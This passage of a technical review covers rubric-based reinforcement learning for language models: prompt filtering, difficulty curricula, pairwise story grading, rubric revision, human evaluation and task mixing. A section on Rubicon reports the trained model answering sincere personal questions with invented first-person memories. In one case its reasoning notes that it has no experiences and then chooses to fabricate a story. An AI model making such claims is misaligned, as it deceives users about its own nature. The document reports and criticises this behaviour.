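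The tutor changed a larger share of prompts on its first pass as the policy grew, from 8.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 40.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Most ordinary WildChat requests would presumably be easy for a much stronger policy. Such a policy would also need a stronger tutor, because an 8-billion-parameter tutor may miss the remaining faults in the policy's answers.

Adding constraints cannot help with prompts that are already too hard. It also made training take 15% longer, so with equal computing time the policy trained on fixed prompts would have received some extra training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less useful for factual questions, safety or conversations with several turns. On a creative writing test, the tutor's policy scored 5.38 for following instructions, compared with 5.21 for the policy trained on fixed prompts, but that score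 does not measure writing quality.

Open-ended prompts can also fail because the grader has no reliable way to tell which of two answers is better, and the tutor is not designed to catch this. It is instructed to leave a prompt alone if the two answers take different approaches, as two stories written from the same prompt often will. The tutor would treat this variety as a sign that the prompt is still useful.

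### Keeping the answers that differ most

A developer can train only on answers that the rubric separates clearly, instead of changing the prompt. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. Each checklist is a rubric of weighted yes-or-no questions. They built WildChecklists, a collection of checklists for 130,000 WildChat instructions.

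Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote each checklist by listing the ways an answer could fail, after being shown answers of varying quality from smaller models. It also graded two answers per prompt from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each checklist item, it scored each answer 25 times from 0 to 100, and the item's score was the average. If a program could check the item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the final score was the average of the model's score and the program's result.

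Viswanathan and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs by making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't use the size of the difference between the two answers' scores, so it treats a nearly tied pair the same as a clear one. The researchers therefore kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one checklist item. Each prompt had only one pair, so discarding a pair also removed its prompt from training.

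This filter uses scores on individual items because answers with similar totals can still differ on those items. Suppose a checklist has two equally weighted items, and one answer scores 90 and 40 on them while the other scores 42 and 90. Their totals are 65 and 66, but they differ by about 50 points on each item. The filter could keep this pair because the answers have different strengths, but the preference would rest on a one-point difference in the total, making the pair a poor example of a better and a worse answer.

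In the ablation, Viswanathan and colleagues compared this filter with one that used the difference in total scores. The choice of filter made almost no difference when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs. When they discarded 90%, performance on FollowBench and InfoBench fell sharply with either filter. They conclude that the checklist rewards matter more than the filter, and that it helps to keep some pairs with smaller differences. Discarding 90% also leaves far less data, though, which may explain most of the fall.

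Other comparisons support the view that a large difference in score is useful only if the score measures something relevant. Two policies, each trained with a different conventional reward model and again on the 40% of pairs with the greatest difference in score, met every constraint in 69.5% and 70.4% of FollowBench cases. This was slightly below the 71.4% of the model before training, while checklist feedback raised it to 75.3%. On InfoBench, checklist feedback raised the score from 78.1% to 84.1%, while using the same 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist lowered it to 76.1%.

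One of the reward models produced a higher score than checklist feedback on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation (41.5% against 37.1%, adjusted for length). The checklists themselves also made less difference in Kim and colleagues' GRPO experiment, where the policy trained on fixed prompts with rubrics from WildChecklists averaged 50.72, only 0.2 points above the one trained with Qwen3-8B's rubrics.

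### When a wide gap points to a bad prompt

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, make nearly the opposite assumption about differences between answers. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, treats a wide gap in quality as a sign that the prompt is unclear, because the model has to guess what the user meant and its guesses vary in quality. They also expect bad prompts to produce some very poor answers.

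One experiment filtered 20,000 WildChat prompts for training Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and DPO trained on the best and worst answer from each set. The filter kept the 4,538 prompts whose worst answer was above the median for worst answers in both length and score, and whose gap between best and worst scores was below the median.

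Training on this smaller set instead of all 20,000 prompts raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 57.8%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 37.9 to 43.1. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 40,000 prompts, the same kind of filter raised the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. These gains are much larger than the tutor's, but the tests and training methods are too different for a direct comparison.

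#### How much the gap itself contributed

The gap rule was the least important part of the filter on most measures. Without it, 6,762 prompts remained, and training on them gave 57.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 42.3 on Arena-Hard. Adding the rule raised these scores by 0.7 and 0.8 points. It made a larger difference of 4.3 points to the AlpacaEval win rate without the length adjustment.

Yu and colleagues also tested each rule separately, measuring results by ArmoRM's average score on a validation set. The score was 0.1831 with no filter and 0.1898 with the full method. Keeping only the half of the prompts with the smallest gaps gave 0.1854, about a third of the full improvement. Keeping only the quarter with the best worst answers gave 0.1880, nearly three quarters of it. Keeping only the half with the largest gaps lowered the score to 0.1799, so a wide gap was a bad sign in this experiment.

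The gap rule was poor at detecting bad prompts, however. GPT-4 rated 31.6% of the unfiltered prompts as low quality. The gap rule reduced that share only to 26.5%, while the rule on the worst answer's score reduced it to 7.9%. Yu and colleagues found that prompts with wide gaps were not necessarily bad. Many were coding or technical questions that left out details needed for a precise answer.

#### Why this does not contradict the need for spread

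The tutor treats a prompt as used up when the policy's answers are uniformly good, while Yu and colleagues' filter keeps prompts whose answers are good and close in score. This is partly because they measure the gap between answers differently. The filter compares the best and worst of 64 answers, while the tutor compares two ordinary rollouts and acts only if they are nearly interchangeable. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 answers will be about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two answers. Even a prompt that passes the filter can therefore give DPO a clear difference to learn from.

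The gap between the best and worst of 64 answers also depends heavily on rare failures. Suppose a model gives a useless answer to a prompt 3% of the time. A set of 64 answers will include at least one useless answer 86% of the time, but a group of eight rollouts will include one only 22% of the time. The DPO method would usually train on that failure as the rejected answer, even if the model's ordinary answers differ in more instructive ways.

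Unusually bad rejected answers can't explain the whole effect. Yu and colleagues kept all the prompts but paired the best answer with one from the bottom quarter instead of the very worst. This raised the validation score only to 0.1842. Removing prompts helped much more, which suggests that something about the prompts themselves was harmful.

Ambiguity is a plausible cause, and it would affect rubrics as well. Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph and writes only "make this better". One rollout corrects the grammar, and another turns the paragraph into an advertisement. If the rubric was written for proofreading, the first will score much higher, and the update will reward the model for guessing what the rubric's author had in mind. Scores vary widely within the group, but the policy learns little about proofreading. Similarly, physicians judging HealthBench answers disagreed twice as much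 when the conversation lacked important information.

A developer therefore needs to know why the answers to a prompt differ. The differences are useful if the answers attempt the same task and some do it better than others. If the answers attempt different tasks, stating what the user wants may fix the prompt, though removing the prompt is simpler. Yu and colleagues got mixed results from selecting prompts by their text alone. Keeping the prompts that a 405-billion-parameter model judged useful gave at most 47.4% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below the 48.4% from using every prompt. But it helped on both of the other tests, raising the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to as much as 42.0, close to the 43.1 from their own filter.

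They suggest that their filter could work for other kinds of reinforcement learning, but they tested it only with DPO. The filter prefers prompts whose worst answers score high, and this preference is the hardest part to carry over to GRPO. Applied strictly to a group of eight rollouts, it would favour prompts the policy has already mastered, which are the most likely to teach it nothing.

### Prompts solved about half the time

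Experiments in mathematics directly support the preference for prompts of middle difficulty. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared prompts of different difficulty across several models and datasets. Models learned most per sample from prompts they solved about half the time. This agrees with the arithmetic for right-or-wrong rewards, where groups of answers that are all right or all wrong are rarest at a pass rate of one half.

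Prompts of middle difficulty are hard to find because a prompt's difficulty changes as the policy improves. Measuring difficulty with new rollouts means generating many answers that training doesn't use. Gao and colleagues instead train a second model alongside the policy to predict the policy's success on each prompt. This model identified prompts of middle difficulty 12.1 times faster than trial rollouts did on one mathematics dataset and 16.9 times faster on another, though these figures cover only the selection step. For training as a whole, they report that the method either reached the highest performance or took much less time to reach a comparable level. The selected problems became harder as training went on.

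*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can* (2026) also uses a small model to predict difficulty, on mathematical and logical problems. Training was up to twice as fast as with randomly chosen prompts. The method matched or beat selection by trial rollouts and used up to 69% less computation to generate answers. Both methods save computation by predicting difficulty, which could be especially useful with rubrics because a grader must also read every trial rollout.

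The selection target would have to change, however, because a middling rubric score doesn't guarantee that scores vary between responses to the same prompt. The team that trained Rubicon with rubric rewards kept prompts with middling scores. This removes prompts with very high or very low scores, but not those whose responses all get the same middling score.

Average scores are still somewhat informative, since prompts with higher average rewards also had less spread in Kim and colleagues' data. Predicting the spread itself, or how often the policy meets each criterion, would suit rubric training better. But selecting prompts with a model trained to predict spread from a grader's scores would also favor prompts that the grader scores inconsistently. This is much less of a concern when a program checks the answers.

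### Easier and harder pairs

Difficulty can also mean how hard it is to tell two answers apart. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call a pair of answers easy if the preferred answer has a much higher reward than the rejected one. An easy pair can come from a hard prompt, such as a correct proof of a difficult theorem paired with a failed attempt, even if the model rarely finds the proof.

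Earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about whether easy or hard pairs are better for training. To separate the effect of difficulty from other causes, Wibisono and colleagues assumed access to an "oracle", a reward model whose scores they treated as correct. Easy pairs consistently gave better results than hard ones in reward model training, DPO and GRPO, especially with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

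This supports the use of pairs with large differences in checklist feedback, though Viswanathan and colleagues found that keeping only the top 10% was too selective. It conflicts more directly with the result that prompts with wide gaps made training worse. The oracle may explain some of the conflict. If the reward is correct by assumption, a large gap is a real difference in quality, whereas a gap in ArmoRM's scores could come from an unclear prompt or a reward model error. But Wibisono and colleagues report that easy pairs kept their advantage with noisy rewards, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. Choosing the best and worst of 64 answers may also matter.

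The GRPO part of the study is the most relevant to rubric training. Its result fits the earlier analysis of grader noise, in which random errors do less harm when answers differ widely in quality. However, a grader that consistently scores long answers higher would produce large score gaps between answers that differ mainly in length. Selecting the pairs with the widest score gaps would then fill the training set with examples of the grader's bias.

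## Training on creative writing prompts

Many of the experiments on choosing prompts relied on right answers or explicit constraints. Story prompts often contain constraints too, but a story can meet them all and still be dull. One example is the prompt "Write a story of at most 500 words, in the first person, about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and include a stopped watch." A program can count the words, and almost any grader can check the point of view and find the watch. Readers will care more about whether the keeper has a distinctive voice and whether anything surprises them.

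Suppose seven of eight rollouts tell nearly the same story, in which the keeper climbs the stairs, remembers his late wife and hears the watch start ticking at dawn. In the eighth, he spends the night writing a petty letter of complaint about the automatic lamp that is replacing him, and the reader slowly realises that he has switched it off. The eighth story is the best, but at 520 words it fails the length check. A rubric with three equally weighted checks therefore gives it 0.67 and the others 1. Under GRPO, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, so training pushes the policy away from the only story with a distinctive voice. If the letter had been 30 words shorter, all eight stories would have scored 1 and the policy would have learned nothing from the difference in quality.

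Adding the criterion "has a distinctive voice" may not help much. A lenient grader could pass all eight stories, and a stricter one could pass and fail similar stories at random. Graders are also unreliable judges of fiction. Even the best untrained grader in LitBench picked the story that readers preferred only 73% of the time. It may be easier for a grader to pick which of two stories has the more distinctive voice, because it doesn't have to decide how distinctive a voice must be to pass.

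### Comparing stories in pairs

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) built a training method on such comparisons in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B and used a frozen copy of the model from before training as the grader, so the method needed no human ratings or stronger model. They used only 200 training prompts. The base model read short stories and tried to write prompts that would recreate them.

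For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories and the grader compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories that it beats:

$$R^{(m)}(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} b_{ij}^{(m)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of stories, and $b_{ij}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the grader prefers story $i$ to story $j$ on that criterion and 0 if not. If the grader recognises the complaint letter as the most distinctive of the lighthouse stories, the letter wins all seven comparisons and scores 1, while the others average 0.43.

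A criterion can never become saturated under this rule, because eight stories share 28 wins and can't all have 3.5. But the grader has to pick winners even when the stories are equally good. If it picked at random, the rewards would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. The method uses Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it at least doesn't scale the random differences up to match those from a consistent ranking.

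Motwani and colleagues also work out when such comparisons can improve a policy. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two stories that the policy writes for the same prompt, and let $q$ be the probability that the grader prefers the better one. The average gain in quality from letting the grader choose between the two is

$$\text{Gap}=\mu\,\nu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|,\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|}$$

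$\mu$ measures how much the stories differ in quality, and $\nu$ measures how much better than chance the grader does, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If stories differ by 0.10 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grader is right 60% of the time whatever the difference, the gain is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 0.01. In an idealized model with small updates, training improves the policy in proportion to this gain, so a mediocre grader can still help, though slowly. The policy doesn't improve if the stories are equally good or the grader guesses, and it gets worse if the grader tends to prefer the worse story.

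To check that the gap is positive for stories, the researchers had untrained Qwen3 models write several stories per prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. The margin grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This suggests that even a small model can recognise some of its own better stories, as judged by GPT-5.2.

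### Introducing criteria one at a time

The method also uses a curriculum, which adds one of the rubric's 13 criteria every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Training starts with whether the story follows the prompt, then adds plot and character. Voice enters only at step 1,100 of 1,300, and originality at step 1,200. In the last phase, originality counts for half the reward, while voice drops to about 4%.

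Changing the target during training is meant to keep the policy from learning to exploit it. In a preliminary test, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

In training with a fixed rubric and pointwise scores, the reward similarly climbed almost to its maximum, while the stories' win rate against the base model levelled off at about 55–65%. According to the conference page for *Rubric Curriculum RL*, baselines "plateau or collapse within a few hundred steps". This baseline's stories also showed signs of collapse. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray symbols or non-English fragments. The full method lowered the repetition score to 7.52, and its win rate, averaged over five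 runs, was still rising when it reached about 75% near the end of training.

The next table separates the effects of the method's two parts. It gives win rates against the base model on two writing benchmarks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, pointwise scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Curriculum, pointwise scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
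| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparison | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparison | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the improvement. The curriculum made almost no difference with pointwise scores and added only one to four points with pairwise ones. A FictionBench run uses 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so four points could easily be chance. Results for the curriculum are mixed on other benchmarks. Elo ratings on Creative Writing Bench, which also come from head-to-head comparisons, were much higher with the curriculum (1577 against 1195). On a third benchmark, which tests whether stories incorporate required elements, pairwise comparison scored slightly higher with a fixed rubric than with the curriculum (82.0 against 80.9).

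The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter much either. Three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench, and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing Bench. Win rates vary so much between these versions of one method that any single one is weak evidence. One of the three orders also has exactly the same figures as the main run on two benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

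Pairwise comparison helped less on medical questions. On HealthBench, a fixed rubric with pointwise scores improved on the base model by 8.3%. The curriculum raised that to 13.4% without pairwise comparison, and adding comparisons raised it to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues explain that a grader can score a criterion such as "lists all side effects" fairly consistently from a single answer. Likewise, in the lighthouse example, a grader can check the word limit in one answer but needs to compare answers to judge the keeper's voice.

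However, pairwise comparison takes a lot of compute. Eight stories need 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 per prompt across all 13 criteria. A grader that gives each story one overall score needs only eight calls.

### Showing the rubric to the writer

A developer can also put the grading criteria in the prompt, so the policy has them when it writes. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a rubric tailored to each writing request. Its grader scores each text on its own, so the method depends on criteria that describe quality precisely.

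The larger Qwen3-32B produces each rubric in three steps. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, at least half of them specific to that request, and explains how a reader could observe each one. It then merges overlapping qualities and drops minor ones until five to eight remain. Finally, it divides each quality into five to eight levels and describes a text at each level. For the lighthouse prompt, the lowest level for voice might describe a generic narrator, while the highest might describe a keeper whose grievances and habits shape every paragraph.

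Each level covers two points, so the maximum for a quality is between 10 and 16. The reward is the total score divided by the sum of the maxima, so a quality with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, whether or not it is more important. The software also gives a text 0.4 when the grading call fails, which could make that text wrongly appear much worse than the others in a group of good texts.

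Zhao and colleagues expanded about 6,000 existing writing prompts to 19,000. Qwen3-32B wrote five texts for each of 15,000 prompts, and the policy learned to imitate the highest-scoring text for each. Reinforcement learning used the remaining roughly 4,000 prompts, with eight texts per prompt. A small model, RubricGen-4B, learned to write rubrics in one step, so a user only needs to supply the request.

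The ablations compare this procedure with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single call. Scores are from WritingBench, a test with 1,000 writing requests.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | All writing | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Imitation with single-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning with single-call rubrics | 0.766 | 0.78 |
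| Imitation with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning with three-step rubrics | 0.863 | 0.84 |

During imitation, three-step rubrics added 0.091, while single-call rubrics did not help. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047 with either kind, about a quarter of the full method's total gain. In literature and art, it added 0.07 with three-step rubrics and 0.13 with single-call rubrics.

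These comparisons don't show how much the policy learned from the reward, because each version changes the rubric in both the prompt and the reward. A rubric in the prompt can help without any training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, scored 0.796 on WritingBench when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its drafts using criteria from RubricGen-4B. WritingBench also grades each text against criteria written for its request, so a good rubric in the prompt may resemble the criteria used for grading. The same model gained less on HelloBench, from 0.641 to 0.700.

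### Replacing criteria that every story meets

A rubric that starts with easy checks can also become more demanding during training. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on video scripts in *RARE*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 5,393 requests covering three kinds of video. When all eight scripts for a request get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 reads them and replaces the criterion with one that targets a remaining difference between them. The grader, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores the same scripts on the new criterion before the policy update. At most three criteria change at a time. Criteria that still separate the scripts, or that no script meets, stay the same.

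One of their examples closely resembles the lighthouse problem. Eight ghost story scripts all got full marks for including the required elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script kept full marks because its reveal accounted for the clues. Another got zero because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

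The new criterion is much closer to what makes a plot work, but it also reflects one taste in endings. Some readers like a ghost story that never explains its ghost, and Motwani and colleagues' criterion for originality covers whether a story leaves the reader with "lingering curiosity". Two developers could therefore train on the same prompt with reasonable rubrics and push endings in opposite directions.

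Tian and colleagues replaced saturated criteria with new ones that either reward a desired quality or penalise a flaw. Flaw criteria worked better, perhaps because they allow different ways of fixing the problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, scripts from the untrained policy averaged 63.66, and ordinary training with a fixed rubric for each request raised this to 71.98. Replacing saturated criteria raised it to 73.96 with desired qualities and 75.80 with flaws, averaged over four runs. Most of the gain came from fixed rubrics and pointwise scores, so that combination does not always perform as poorly as it did in the story experiments. Two other methods of changing rubrics during training, which the researchers adapted to scripts, scored below the fixed rubrics.

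The flaw criteria produced some difference in scores in 78% of 3,336 cases where the scripts had tied. Gains on WritingBench were small. The untrained policy scored 8.22 out of 10, a policy trained with fixed rubrics scored 8.26, and one trained with replacements scored 8.34.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring rules as well as the criteria during training. Every five steps, a language-model agent checks recent answers and their scores for problems such as high marks for bad answers. It then proposes several revised reward systems and tests them on the same answers. Training adopts a revision only if it fixes the problem without damaging distinctions that were already useful. A revision might turn a graded score into a checklist, or deduct points for a particular fault. For the lighthouse prompt, it could replace the yes-or-no length check with a small deduction for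 each extra word, so that a story 20 words over the limit would lose little.

Li and colleagues trained a model on 944 writing instructions and used Qwen3.5-27B as the grader. Their system scored highest under all three model judges and improved on the starting policy by 2.107 points for writing and 4.767 for roleplay. The approach addresses a weakness of fixed scoring, but higher scores from model judges don't establish whether readers would notice the improvement.

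### Do readers see the improvement?

Most of the scores for these methods come from other language models, which may share the training grader's preferences. For the video scripts, GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and the replacements and also graded the final test. Qwen3-32B supplied the rubrics, model answers and rewards for *Writer-R1*, and the main WritingBench grader is also a Qwen model. On the script test, the trained 4-billion-parameter policy scored 75.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.43, but the gap probably reflects what the test rewards more than a difference in writing quality.

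Using several graders from different companies helps somewhat. Stories from Motwani and colleagues' trained policy beat the base model's 69.3% of the time with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 65.4% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude scored stories one at a time, it scored the trained policy slightly below the base model (40.0 against 40.8). For *Writer-R1*, three other model graders all found improvement over the base models, but they ranked literature and art as the 4-billion-parameter policy's weakest area. The main grader had placed that policy ahead of LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter writing model, there, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5.1 reversed the order. Different models can also make the same mistake, as they did on English scripts in WritingPreferenceBench.

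Blind tests with people are therefore more informative. In the largest, three professional annotators each compared the same 500 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from Motwani and colleagues' trained policy and one from the base model, in random order. The annotators preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time overall, and 66.1% of the time when asked which was more interesting and original. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. With this many pairs, the preference is very unlikely to be chance, and the annotators did not significantly favour longer stories. GPT-5.2's 73.9% on FictionBench is close to the annotators' 70.5%, though the prompts were different.

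This is good evidence that rubric training can make a small model's stories better. It doesn't show that the curriculum caused the improvement, because the annotators didn't compare the full method with the simpler methods. None of their seven questions covered voice separately, either.

The published samples suggest that some of the improvement is in basic competence, though two samples prove little. In a story about a hacker on a first date, the base model repeats a passage about banned trading cards almost word for word, while the trained policy's version has no such repetition. But the story was supposed to be almost entirely internal monologue, and the trained version relies heavily on dialogue. Both of the trained policy's sample stories also spell out a lesson near the end, although one of the 13 criteria is to avoid moralizing conclusions.

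For the video scripts, five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs, and each pair received three ratings. The majority of raters preferred the policy trained with replacement criteria in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed rubrics in 13, while nine pairs were tied or unresolved. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives the policy trained with replacement criteria a win rate of 70.8%, with a confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The sample is small and the raters were not writers, but this test isolates the effect of changing the rubric.

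Four experts also scored anonymized texts for Zhao and colleagues. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. The experts used the same criteria and scale as the model graders, so their scores measure how well each text met a rubric, which may differ from which text they would rather read.

### Variety among the stories

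Training can improve a policy's individual stories while making them more alike. Suppose training correctly rewards a story written as a lighthouse keeper's complaint letter, and the policy then answers every lighthouse prompt with a complaint letter. Each letter might beat the base model's story, so the policy would have a high win rate, but a user who asked for eight drafts would get eight versions of the same idea.

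Motwani and colleagues report two measures related to variety. Entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next word, ended at 93% of its starting value with the full method and at 73% with a fixed rubric and pointwise scores. The score for repeated phrases was also better with the full method. These results are encouraging, but neither measure compares the premises, characters or endings of different stories, so a policy could do well on both while reusing the same plot. The main results for *Writer-R1* and *RARE* concern quality rather than variety.

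One experiment rewarded variety directly by giving a bonus to stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the other rollouts. The win rate fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench and from 69.3% to 48.9% on Creative Writing Bench, although the score on the benchmark with required elements rose from 80.9 to 82.2. These results don't prove that variety and quality conflict, because too large a bonus could reward stories for being odd. A more direct test would collect many stories for each prompt before and after training and have readers judge how many different ideas the stories contain.

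## How the mix of prompts changes what a model learns

Developers usually want one model to write stories, follow formatting rules and solve mathematics problems. Training the model on any one of these tasks changes the weights it uses for all of them, so it can improve at one task and get worse at another. How much worse it gets depends on which kinds of prompts the developer combines, and sometimes on their order.

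### Choosing prompts to fit the rubrics

Rubicon, a model trained by researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, is an early large test of rubric rewards on several kinds of task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual order by building a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models, before looking for prompts to match. They wanted tasks on which checking an answer is much easier than writing one. Starting from the rubric lets a developer decide how to check an answer before collecting prompts.

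For tasks with strict constraints, a language model generated writing instructions and short programs to check whether a text follows them. One published program gives a point if the text contains the word "education". For creativity and empathy, experts chose the qualities they wanted, found examples of them in existing data and used those examples to generate more tasks. The published general rubric for these tasks has only three broad criteria: the connection with the user, the value of the ideas and the quality of the writing.

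The prompts came from a private collection of more than 900,000 items, including forum questions, exams and conversations. The base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered the prompts, and graders scored the answers. Huang and colleagues kept only prompts whose scores fell in a middle band. They reasoned that the model had little to learn from prompts with very high scores, and that very low scores might indicate a noisy or poor prompt. They filtered again between stages of training, and about 5,000 samples remained. Huang and colleagues report neither the limits of the band nor a comparison with unfiltered prompts, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

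The first of two training stages focused on following instructions, with rewards from programs and fixed rubrics. The second covered creative and social tasks, using reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts.

| Test | What it measures | Base model | Rubicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Creative writing | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | Writing of many kinds | 75.65 | 80.11 |
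| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval | Simple instructions that a program can check | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie | Writing under combined constraints | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.68 | 60.79 |
| Average | | 65.29 | 70.50 |

Rubicon's average score across the seven tests rose by 5.2 points, which put it 2.4 points ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3. More than a third of the gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing, not how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain would be 3.9 points. The score fell only on IFEval, by 1.85 points, even though the whole first stage had focused on following instructions.

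Huang and colleagues also report that Rubicon kept its general abilities, citing gains on two mathematics competitions. The larger gain, 4.2 points on AIME 2024, is little more than one of the test's 30 problems. Scores fell from 63.0 to 60.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Scores for general knowledge and common sense rose slightly. The training seems to have done little harm overall, but it may have weakened the model's programming.

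### A lesson that the benchmarks did not measure

One published example shows a change that none of these tests was designed to detect. Huang and colleagues asked both models, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The base model replied that it doesn't have emotions or personal moments as people do, and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in the first person, without disclosing that the story was invented.

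The paper presents this as a success in controlling style. The rubric rewards a plain, restrained narrative with concrete physical details and insights that come from "lived experience". Any hint of artificiality, such as "AI-speak", counts as a serious failure. A reply that opens by saying the speaker is an AI would probably score badly. No criterion covers whether the speaker could have had the experience.

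In a second example, a user asks in Chinese whether the model's parents spoiled it as a child. The trained model's reasoning includes the fact that an AI has no real experiences, then proposes inventing a story. The answer omits that fact and describes a father who carried the narrator to school on his back, ending with the narrator's own daughter.

These criteria would do no harm if the prompt asked for a monologue by a mountaineer, but they reward a false claim when the prompt is a sincere question about the model itself. A developer could leave out such questions, reword them as requests for fiction, or add a criterion about honesty. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the training set contained personal questions. If it contained only requests for fiction, the habit must have spread from stories to ordinary conversation, and removing personal questions would not prevent it. Two selected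 examples also can't show how often the trained model makes such claims.

The rubric did not fully control the style either. It specifies short, plain sentences, but the output describes the hiker's body as "a symphony of ache" and the mountain as responding "like a whispered secret".

### Training on one kind of prompt

Huang and colleagues trained separate policies on each kind of task to see how the tasks affect each other. Training only on creative and empathy prompts lowered the score on Collie by 6.0 points and on IFEval by 5.9. Training only on instruction-following prompts lowered the score on EQ-Bench3 by 2.2 points. They call this a "seesaw effect" and attribute it to conflicting objectives.

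The earlier lighthouse story shows how such a conflict could arise. If the rubric covers only voice and originality, a 520-word story loses no points for exceeding a 500-word limit. After thousands of updates with such a rubric, a policy may become less likely to follow limits in general. Training only on limits could instead weaken voice and originality, because a flat story within the limit gets full marks.

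Huang and colleagues describe the two-stage schedule as a pragmatic way to limit this conflict and do not claim that it is a definitive solution. They say that training on different types of task together often reduced overall performance, but they publish no scores from a mixed run. Rubicon lost much less on IFEval than the policy trained only on creative prompts. That could be because the constraints came first, or because the training included constraints at all.

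### Stages or a single mixture

*CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) made the missing comparison with Qwen3-4B, using 8,000 prompts each for mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Programs scored the mathematics and instruction-following answers, and a language model scored the chat answers. The next table gives average test scores for each skill.

| Training | Mathematics | Chat | Instruction following |
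|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Instructions only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| All three mixed together | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |
| Instructions, then chat, then mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Instructions, then mathematics, then chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 35.3 |

Training on one kind of prompt improved the matching skill by 7 to 10 points and usually lowered other skills by one or two. Some of these losses are no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Chat training raised instruction following by 2.0 points, whereas Rubicon's creative and empathy prompts lowered it. Ordinary chat requests often contain explicit instructions, so training on a broad set of them may give a model some practice at following constraints.

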